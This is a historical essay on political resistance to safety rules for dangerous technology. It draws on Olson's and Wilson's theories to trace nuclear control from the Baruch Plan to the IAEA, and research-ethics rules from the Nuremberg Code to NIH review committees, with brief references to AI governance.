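# Political resistance to governing dangerous technology: nuclear, human-subjects and export control rules since 1945, and AI

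## Who gains from unrestricted use, and what counts as partial success

Since 1945 governments have tried to restrict technologies and practices that do a lot of good but can also do great harm. Many are dual-use, meaning that the same reactor, machine tool or computer has both ordinary and dangerous uses. Three bodies of rules have the longest record. Nuclear rules, centred on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), restrict weapons tests and the spread of bomb-making material and skill. Rules on experiments on people require researchers to get their subjects' consent and, in the United States, advance approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the research institution. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they sell listed goods or knowledge abroad. From 1949 to 1994 Western states coordinated such controls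 against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. More recently the United States has put export controls on chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and American legislators have fought over AI safety laws.

All of these rules met organised resistance, yet they exist and several of them partly work. We might expect the resistance to win, because a safety rule usually protects many people a little and imposes large losses on a few. The many have a diffuse interest in the rule, meaning each has so little at stake that they seldom organise. The few have a concentrated interest, meaning each stands to lose enough to have a strong reason to organise.

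### Why the few organise

The standard account of the advantage of small groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson showed that rational people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, though many earlier scholars had assumed they would. Each member benefits from the group's success whether or not he helped, and in a large group his own help changes almost nothing. So he leaves the work to others, which economists call free riding, and if everyone reasons this way nobody does the work. Olson allowed for exceptions where the group is small, where someone can force the members to contribute, or where contributors get something that others do not (a "selective incentive").

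Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five firms 200 million dollars and would be worth 20 dollars to each of 100 million people. The firms together would lose 1 billion dollars and the public would gain 2 billion. Suppose also that one firm can lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending 10 million dollars on lobbying. On average that saves the firm 20 million dollars, so the campaign is profitable even if the other four do nothing. The five can also agree to share the bill, and each will notice if another fails to pay. A member of the public has only 20 dollars at stake, so if a letter to a legislator changes the odds by one in a million, the expected return on writing it is two thousandths of a cent. If everyone gave 50 cents, the public would have 50 million dollars, as much as all five firms at 10 million each, but nobody has a selfish reason to give the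 50 cents.

Olson (2008), in the dictionary of economics entry *collective action*, illustrated the general point with similar numbers. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of his own effort, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Lobbying in his time fitted this pattern. Olson reported that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s represented business, and that the median trade association in the metal products industry had between 24 and 50 members.

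Two of his refinements matter for dangerous technology. Business as a whole is a large, badly organised group. Single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws, so an industry is strongest when its issue stays narrow. Professions are also large groups, but some have used selective incentives to organise. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services, which members wanted anyway.

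The people a safety rule protects are also hard to organise. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. The same is true of future victims of a reactor accident or a careless drug trial.

### How safety rules pass anyway

In a 1980 book, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who bears the burden and who benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of that book, lists the four resulting types. The table adds an example of each.

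| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over many | Spread over many | Majoritarian | Old-age pensions out of a payroll tax |
| Fall on a few | Go to a few | Interest group | Limits on truck weights, with railways against truckers |
| Spread over many | Go to a few | Client | A tax loophole for one industry |
| Fall on a few | Spread over many | Entrepreneurial | Emission limits for car makers |

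A safety rule usually belongs in the last row, which is named after the political entrepreneur, someone who makes a career or a cause of speaking for people who have not organised themselves. The classification is rougher than it looks. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance who will gain and who will lose, and this is probably normal with a new technology.

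Ostrom notes that scholars came to call Olson's claim about large groups the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is false. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick 1998), an essay on why environmental laws pass, reports that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later. Melnick judges Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". Some people do give money to a cause they believe in. More important, an entrepreneur who can credibly threaten to rouse the public need not organise it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader did this by giving votes in Congress pro- or anti-consumer labels that journalists and rival candidates could use. Competition between politicians can have the same effect. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent at the next election, competed to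 propose stronger action on clean air, and the resulting law required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars.

Safety rules also win support from people who profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle called coalitions of moral and self-interested supporters "Baptists and bootleggers", after the churchgoers who want bars shut on Sunday and the illegal sellers who profit when they are. American makers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer endorsed the treaty against those chemicals once they saw a profit in it. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, and the ozone case supports him because the companies came to the treaty late and Congress later taxed their windfall away.

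Timing often decides whether the diffuse interest prevails. A focusing event is a disaster or scandal that suddenly draws public and political attention to a danger. It briefly gives the diffuse interest known victims, a culprit, and legislators who fear the voters, all of which it normally lacks. Melnick cites the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who observed in 1955 that most regulatory laws come out of brief moments of intense agitation, after which attention fades and the agency is left to deal with the industry alone. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument and wrote strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue into their laws, so that the laws would remain effective after public attention faded.

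Bernstein feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) went further, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance because it keeps new competitors out. That was too strong, because business has also fought costly rules and failed to stop them, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, call it capture only if the industry itself intended and brought about a repeated shift away from the public interest. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define and suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed,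 which at least provides a standard for judging an agency.

Opponents of regulation also cite regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the risk of capture as one reason against a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws make capture more likely because the technology changes fast and the companies know more than their regulators.

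A side payment is something a rule's supporters give its opponents to win their acceptance, such as money, an exemption or a permitted activity. In the example of the five firms, the government could refund the firms their whole 1 billion dollars and the public would still be 1 billion ahead. Legislators often prefer to offer concessions in the rule itself. A grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms or plants from a new requirement, costs the treasury nothing but leaves the existing danger in place. Something similar happened in 1977, when American environmentalists allied with producers of high-sulphur coal. The coalition got a law that made power plants clean their smoke with scrubbers, which kept the dirty coal in use. According to a study that Melnick cites, obvious alternatives would have been cheaper and cleaner.

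### Opponents who are not businesses

Corporations, trade associations and professional associations made up about 52 per cent of the 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington lobbies, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. State and local governments made up 12 per cent, and foreign governments 7 per cent.

Governments and professions matter even more with dangerous technology than these numbers suggest. Armed forces stand to lose a weapon or the freedom to use it as they see fit, and weapons laboratories the tests on which their budgets and their staff's skills depend. A rule on experiments gives physicians and other researchers fewer subjects and slows their work, and they can say with some justification that patients will wait longer for a cure. A state without nuclear weapons may refuse to sign away the option of building one even if it has no plan to do so,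 since a neighbour might build one first.

Olson's logic extends fairly easily to armies and governments. He called a very large firm with a political interest all its own a "group of one", which has no free riders. An army is in much the same position, and so is a government that faces a treaty. An army also has an advantage that no company can match, because legislators ask it whether the country would be safe under the rule.

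### An interested party can be right

If the rule in this example were worth 5 dollars to each person instead of 20, the public would gain 500 million dollars while the firms still lost 1 billion, so the rule would do more harm than good. The firms' campaign would look the same, because each firm would still have 200 million dollars at stake. How hard they fight is therefore no evidence about whether the rule is good. Carrigan and Coglianese make a related criticism of Stigler, that he assumed private interests conflict with the public interest without showing it.

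Regulators and campaigners have interests too. According to DeLong, Wilson's book describes officials at the US Food and Drug Administration who fear approving another thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, far more than they fear the deaths of patients whom a drug still under review might have saved. A drug company that complains of delay under such a regulator is defending its profits, but it may also be right. Environmental groups rely mainly on publicity, and Melnick writes that they often exaggerate risks and hide costs to get it. Even a rule that does good on balance can have real victims. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug-safety requirements, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can.

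So the argument has to be judged on evidence. Exporters, for example, often argue that a control is pointless because buyers can get the same item from another country ("foreign availability"). Their motive is plain, but one can check whether another country sells the item and how good it is.

### Judging a partial constraint

Few rules on dangerous technology stop everything they were meant to stop. Most are partial constraints. They prevent some dangerous uses, but others remain legal, fall outside the rules, or are banned without enforcement. How far such a rule has succeeded depends on what it covers, whether people obey it, and what would have happened without it.

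A rule's coverage depends mostly on its text, which sets out the materials, experiments, buyers and states it applies to. Exemptions and side payments usually show up there. Obedience depends on inspection, penalties and habit, and it is easy to overstate because a signed form or a ratified treaty leaves a better record than a quiet violation. The hardest question is what would have happened without the rule, since nobody has observed that. Firms may have been about to stop the activity anyway. A rule may also move the dangerous activity to a place where it does not apply, so that local figures improve while the danger remains.

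When a rule falls short on several of these points, the losses multiply. In the earlier example of a rule worth 2 billion dollars, we can suppose that each of the five firms causes a fifth of the harm. If the rule covers three firms, they obey it four fifths of the time, and a quarter of the harm avoided would have ended anyway, the rule provides 2 billion × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 720 million dollars' worth of protection. That is 36 per cent of what its sponsors hoped for, but still more than the 600 million dollars it can cost the three firms.

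Nuclear weapons show how much depends on the last of these factors. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, counts this limited spread among the clear successes of nuclear governance, whose record he otherwise calls mixed. But Kennedy's number was a guess, and alliances or expense may have kept some governments from acquiring the bomb even without a treaty. Crediting the rules with the difference requires cases of governments that wanted the weapon and gave it up because of the rules.

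## Atomic energy control, 1945 to 1957

The first plan to control nuclear weapons came before there was a nuclear industry to resist it. At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government owned the plants that made them. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how an international body might control the technology. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a public electricity authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, drafted most of their report. The other three were executives at Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the technology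 everywhere, including in the United States.

### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants first considered having nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they complied, but concluded that this could not work. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors, by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, can also enrich it for weapons. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product. By one estimate the consultants cited, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and understand the process as well as its operators did.

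So the consultants looked for a bottleneck and found it in uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They listed the activities that bring a country close to a bomb: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and extracting plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. An Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research with radioactive materials and running small research reactors.

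The monopoly was meant to make violations easy to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened. Other governments could act without waiting for evidence of what the ore was for, which they would need if nations were allowed to mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". They also expected that an agency which built reactors and did research would attract better scientists than a police force could, and would know enough to spot new ways of making a bomb.

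The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country where they stood. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would still have their own. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, but the report set no date for ending American bomb production.

The weakest part was the treatment of power reactors. The consultants hoped to leave many of these in national hands by "denaturing" the fuel, mixing in another isotope to make it useless as an explosive. They admitted that a government could reverse this, but thought it might need two or three years to get a few bombs out of one reactor. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations, reports that other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical.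 General Leslie Groves, the army officer who had run the bomb project and who opposed international control, rightly made the same criticism.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June to the UN's new atomic energy commission, he kept the Authority but demanded fixed penalties for violations, with no great-power veto over those penalties in the Security Council. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement because, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

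According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also shifted responsibility for mining and refining from the Authority towards private industry and made a survey of uranium resources the first step. The survey would have revealed one of the Soviet Union's few secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could still withdraw. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before deciding whether to go on with the game.

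The veto was probably the least important issue, though it got most of the attention. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had emphasized the issue so much in public that he could hardly give way on it.

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its atomic weapons before any system of control existed. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.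 At the end of 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that scholars of AI governance still draw cautionary lessons from this failure. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was enough to defeat the plan, whatever Baruch or the generals did. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the consultants' original plan needed them as much as Baruch's did, because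 the Authority's geologists had to be able to survey any region. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better policymaking in Washington would have prevented it.

Interest groups influenced what the United States offered, but they do not seem to have decided the Soviet answer. The armed forces opposed international control, and Republicans supported it less than Democrats did. Baruch's advisers included a mining executive, Fred Searls, and one likely motive for the change on mining was to preserve private industry's autonomy. If Stalin had accepted the offer, these groups might well have stopped the treaty in the Senate.

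Secrecy helped the American opponents more than any campaign did. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium. He kept the buying secret, so few people could question the forecast. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior administrators of wartime science, had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with Groves. Truman got his belief in a long monopoly from Groves, and a government that expects a monopoly to last twenty years has little reason to bargain it away. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs,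 and at the end of that year the country had about seven.

### Scientists against the army's bill

Interest groups had far more effect on the domestic law. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to write. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers, and it would have set long prison sentences for security breaches. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger scientists from the wartime laboratories did not. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give interviews and explain the physics to legislators.

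The scientists are a good example of Olson's small group, since each of them faced working under the bill's secrecy rules for the rest of his career. They also had technical knowledge that legislators badly wanted, since hardly anyone in Congress knew how a bomb worked. Their private interest in open research coincided with a wider public interest in keeping the army from controlling the whole field. They were also willing to use the army's own arguments. To discredit military management, Leo Szilard, a physicist who opposed secrecy, complained that the army's official account of the bomb project had given too much away.

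Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945 to create a full-time civilian commission. It might have passed much as he wrote it, but in February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States. Groves may have leaked the story. Support for military control rose, and McMahon's side had to make concessions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army in January 1947.

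The Act reserved all five seats on the AEC for civilians. The armed forces got a liaison committee that the AEC had to consult on military matters, with a right of appeal that could reach the president. A military officer had to head the AEC's weapons division, and the president could order the AEC to deliver bombs to the forces. The secrecy rules were as strict as the army could have wanted, covering all data on making weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power, unless the AEC declassified them.

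Civilian control had some effect. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs and Truman refused, although the military held most of the stockpile by the end of the 1950s. Civilian control did not limit the number of weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 American and Soviet warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959, and the civilian AEC built most of them. The fight over civilian control also used up the scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy into it than into examining the plans for international control.

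### Promoter and regulator

Under the 1946 Act the government owned all fissile material and every plant that produced it, so the AEC mainly supervised itself and its contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under AEC licences. It required the AEC both to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. These duties conflicted because every safety requirement made reactors more expensive, and Congress judged the AEC by whether reactors got built.

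The conflict showed almost at once, when a group of companies led by the Detroit Edison utility applied in 1956 to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they lacked enough evidence to say it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep their report from being published. Trade unions sued but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

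Companies still hesitated to build reactors, because one accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would cover only 60 million dollars per reactor, and manufacturers told Congress they could not go ahead on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided for another 500 million from the Treasury and capped total liability for an accident at 560 million. That year, a study for the AEC put the property damage from a worst-case accident at up to 7 billion dollars. After such an accident, insurers would have paid less than 1 per cent of the damage and taxpayers about 7 per cent, and victims would have had no legal claim to the rest.

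The industry had a real argument for a cap, since insurers had no record of accidents from which to price the risk, and the study described the worst case as extremely unlikely. But a cap also weakens an owner's reason to spend money on safety. It was an unusual side payment because it went to companies that the government was trying to attract into the business. Safety advocates also gained from the law. After the Detroit affair, Congress required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every power reactor.

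The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974. By then its own engineers were publicly questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics in Congress no longer trusted it to judge. President Nixon also wanted a separate licensing agency, partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster during the oil crisis. The Energy Reorganization Act gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons and research work to another agency. The AEC is a doubtful example of regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, though it is often cited as one, because Congress had told it to promote the industry when the industry barely existed.

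### Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In its dealings with other countries, the United States had relied on secrecy since 1946, but the Soviet test of 1949 showed that this had failed. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a bargain to the UN, soon called "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would give uranium and fissile material from their stocks to an international agency, which would lend them out for medicine, farming and electricity. Countries that accepted help would promise not to use it for weapons and would let inspectors check. The 1954 Act made the American part possible by allowing nuclear cooperation with other countries.

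The countries that expected to receive the agency's help objected to its inspections. India's chief spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme. He argued that states rich enough to do without the help would escape inspection, as would states that already had bombs, so the burden would fall on poor countries with no weapons. He objected most to a draft clause that let the agency take charge of the plutonium from reactors. India had little uranium but plenty of thorium, and Bhabha planned to use plutonium to start reactors that would run on thorium. An agency that held the plutonium could have decided how fast India's power programme grew. The Soviet Union supported some of these objections.

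Bhabha was defending India's freedom to build a bomb as well as its electricity supply, but his complaint about unequal treatment was accurate. At the conference that settled the agency's statute in October 1956, France and Switzerland helped broker a compromise. A country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it had or was building, and would deposit only the surplus. India also benefited from the rules for the agency's governing board, which reserved seats for the most technically advanced country in each region.

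The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in July 1957. Like the AEC, it was meant to both spread nuclear technology and check that nobody misused it. Its inspectors had strong formal rights, including access at all times to places and records, but only in projects that the agency supported or where the governments concerned had asked for inspection. Joining the IAEA did not oblige a country to open its own plants to inspection. The agency would report serious violations to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove still applied.

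The fuel bank, which was supposed to give the agency its leverage, hardly functioned. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most buyers preferred to deal directly with a supplier government. IAEA inspections therefore spread mainly where an exporter insisted on them. Rosenthal and Stern, in an extract in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, explain that before the NPT, inspections covered only the plants and materials named in each agreement. A government could accept inspectors at an imported reactor while running an uninspected one built with its own resources. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected a similar arrangement in 1946, in which international inspectors would have checked national plants, but under the IAEA's version the inspectors would not see all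 the plants.

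## Rules for medical experiments, 1947 to 1971

The modern rules for experiments on people date from the same years as the Baruch Plan, and no government vetoed them. But most American doctors assumed the rules did not apply to them, and until the 1960s hardly anyone with power over research told them otherwise.

### The Nuremberg Code

In 1946 and 1947 an American court at Nuremberg tried 23 people, nearly all of them doctors, for crimes that included deadly experiments on concentration camp prisoners. It convicted 16. In their verdict the judges listed ten principles for permissible experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent, free of force, deceit and pressure, and aware of the experiment's purpose, length and hazards. Whoever runs the experiment has a personal duty to make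 sure of this. Most of the other principles limit risk. For example, researchers must test on animals first and must stop if the experiment is likely to injure or kill the subject.

Read literally, the Code would have ended much American research, because small children and badly confused patients cannot legally consent, and prisoners may not be free to refuse. The defence at Nuremberg knew this. According to Lederer's *The Cold War and Beyond*, a history of deceptive American experiments, one defence lawyer produced a 1945 issue of Life magazine with photographs of American prison inmates in a malaria experiment. He asked a prosecution witness, a German psychiatrist, whether such work was admissible, and the witness said it was not.

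The Nuremberg Code had no legal force, as MIT Technology Review points out, and nobody had the job of enforcing it. The magazine quotes Jay Katz, a psychiatrist and law professor at Yale, on how doctors saw it: "It was a good ethics code for barbarians." Katz disagreed, arguing in *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) that the judges had meant it for ordinary hospital research too. The American Medical Association had adopted three short rules in December 1946, one of which required voluntary consent, but printed them in its journal among other items of business.

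The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to examine Cold War research, found that doctors treated healthy subjects and patients differently. Researchers customarily asked healthy volunteers for consent, a practice that went back at least to the Army's yellow fever experiments of 1900. With patients, they relied on the patients' trust in their doctors. The custom was therefore weakest for the people who most needed it, because patients who depend on a doctor for treatment are in a poor position to refuse him.

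### A secret order

The Defense Department went further than the medical profession, at least in writing. In 1952 one of its lawyers recommended adopting the Code for military research, and a medical council in the department agreed. Other committees there objected that a written policy might slow research. One committee's secretary warned that such a policy "would focus unnecessary attention on the legal aspects of the subject".

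Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, signed the order anyway on 26 February 1953. The Wilson memorandum copied most of the Code almost word for word. It added that subjects had to consent in writing before a witness, and that the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment in writing. The memorandum applied only to research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, and it was top secret. Lederer says it was declassified in 1954, but its declassification stamp is from August 1975. She suspects that secrecy kept many military researchers from seeing it.

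The Army then narrowed the rule in practice. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises the Army's 1975 inquiry into its own chemical tests. Participants at a meeting in March 1953 suggested that non-hazardous tests should need no approval, and gave the example of sending men in gas masks through chambers full of mustard gas. The Army's detailed guidelines, which followed in June, did not specify which experiments needed approval. That August the Army submitted seven projects for approval, but not Operation Top Hat, an exercise in Alabama in which soldiers tested ways of cleaning off mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents. The soldiers had not volunteered and did not know what the tests involved. The Army justified this on the grounds that the exercise fell within their line of duty.

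By 1957 researchers were testing stronger nerve agents on the grounds that this extended projects approved years earlier. In 1959 the Secretary of the Army gave blanket approval to all work with "non-lethal incapacitating agents". Some projects were reviewed because of the memorandum, but the Army never needed to campaign against it, because the Army decided what counted as an experiment and its soldiers could hardly complain about breaches of a rule they did not know existed.

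### Thalidomide and the consent clause of 1962

The first American statute to require consent from research subjects began as a bill to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1958. He wanted to weaken drug patents so that competition would bring prices down. The companies resisted, and his bill might well have failed without the thalidomide disaster.

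Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe also prescribed for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in about 12,000 babies, according to Alexandria University's *History of Research Ethics*. The American company Richardson-Merrell had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026) recounts that the official in charge, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, including on pregnancy. During the war she had worked on quinine, which can harm a foetus. The FDA did not approve the application, but the company had meanwhile given the drug to American doctors for trials, and many of their patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

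Thalidomide was a focusing event of the kind Bernstein described, and Congress passed the Drug Amendments within months. According to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. The law required stricter testing, but Congress deleted most of Kefauver's provisions on prices, so the companies kept the patents and prices he had set out to attack.

Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, added a clause on consent. It required doctors testing a new drug to tell patients that it was experimental and get their agreement, except where the doctors considered this "not feasible" or, in their professional judgement, against the patient's interests. The exception had some justification, because unconscious patients cannot consent, and many doctors at the time hid cancer diagnoses from patients, which asking for consent to a cancer drug would have revealed. But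 it also let doctors decide for themselves when they had to get consent.

In August 1966 the FDA published a much narrower reading of the exceptions to consent. Investigators would need written consent in all but exceptional cases, and consent was "not feasible" only if the doctor could not communicate with the patient or a representative. In October the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association contested this in a memorandum to the FDA's commissioner, cited by ACHRE, that referred him to the congressional debate of 1962. There was a reasonable legal case against the FDA, because Congress had left the decision to the doctor's judgement and the agency was taking away most of that discretion. In 1967 the FDA kept its narrow reading of the exceptions but allowed oral consent in the last and largest stage of drug trials.

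### Cancer cells in Brooklyn

The 1962 clause applied only to drugs. In July 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to learn how quickly weak, chronically ill people would reject them. Southam believed that the cells were harmless and that the word "cancer" would only frighten people, so the patients were told that they were taking part in a test but not that the injections contained cancer cells. Three doctors had objected that the patients were incapable of consenting, but Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine, let the work go ahead.

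New York's Board of Regents, which licenses doctors, found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct. It suspended their licences, then stayed the suspension and put them on probation for a year. In 1967 the American Association for Cancer Research elected Southam vice president, and he became its president a year later. Some members may have thought the deception wrong but voted for him because of his scientific work. Even so, his election makes it hard to believe that professional disapproval alone would have deterred the next researcher.

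The case worried the US Public Health Service, which had helped pay for the experiment. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) draws on internal files and interviews with the officials involved to trace how the Service came to regulate research. When a lawsuit over the injections reached court, the hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence. The Service refused, and the parties settled. But at a meeting of the Service's advisers in September 1965, one participant said that the Service "would look pretty bad" in court because it had no system for finding out how researchers used its money.

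### Review by colleagues

Since 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Service's research arm, had required a committee to review every study of healthy volunteers at its own hospital. It had no such rule for the universities and hospitals that received its grants. In 1962 researchers at Boston University asked 86 university departments of medicine about their practice, and 52 replied. Nine had a written procedure for research on people, but only two of these covered clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

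James Shannon, the director of NIH, wanted to change this. He was particularly troubled by a surgeon who had put an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at his university. Shannon thought the operation had no chance of helping the patient or teaching anyone anything. But the group he asked to study the problem advised against federal rules. Its report of November 1964, known as the Livingston report after the official who led the work, argued that an NIH code would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort the carrying out of clinical research". The group preferred that a professional body write principles. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory", because it implied that what scientists did with NIH's money was none of the agency's business.

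He took a proposal to the National Advisory Health Council, whose members included doctors and scientists from outside the government. He thought it much better for such people to announce restrictions on their own work than for federal officials to do so. The council agreed in December 1965, and Surgeon General William Stewart issued the policy on 8 February 1966. An institution that wanted a grant for research on people now had to have a committee of the researcher's colleagues review the project first. The committee had to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, how the researcher would get their consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. These committees were the forerunners of today's institutional review boards. The policy did not define informed consent or list experiments that a committee had to reject.

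Shannon, who had made the policy, later recalled that opposition was minimal. He may have remembered its reception kindly, but the policy gave researchers little to oppose. They kept control of the decisions, because the people who judged a project worked at the same institution and would need approval for their own projects. Defining standards locally was a large concession to the profession, and smaller ones followed. From July 1966 an institution could give one general assurance instead of one for each grant. In 1967 the Service stopped requiring institutions to certify that they had reviewed each application, because some found this "bothersome", but it restored the requirement in 1969.

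Social psychologists had a better complaint, because some of their experiments work only if the subject does not know what is being studied. Full disclosure would have made this mostly harmless research impossible. In December 1966 the Service conceded that some behavioural studies did not need fully informed consent.

The policy reached a large part of American medical research. In 1970 NIH had more than 11,000 grants, of which just over 30 per cent involved human subjects, so the committees were responsible for more than 3,000 projects. The number of dangerous experiments they stopped is much less clear. Shannon said the Service had done its duty if it was convinced that each institution had an adequate way of reviewing research, but an institution could have a committee that seldom refused anything. The policy also did not cover the Service's own research until late 1967, and even after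 that the Service continued its study of untreated syphilis in black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, until the press exposed it in 1972. In April 1971 the parent department extended the review requirement to everything it funded that might put subjects at risk, and told committees to keep records of how researchers obtained consent.

### Beecher's 22 examples

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine describing 22 experiments he considered unethical. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, which can lead to rheumatic fever. In another, researchers gave hepatitis virus to children at Willowbrook, a New York institution for the mentally disabled. The parents had agreed, but Beecher noted that the published reports did not record what anyone had told them about the danger.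 He also included Southam's experiment with cancer cells.

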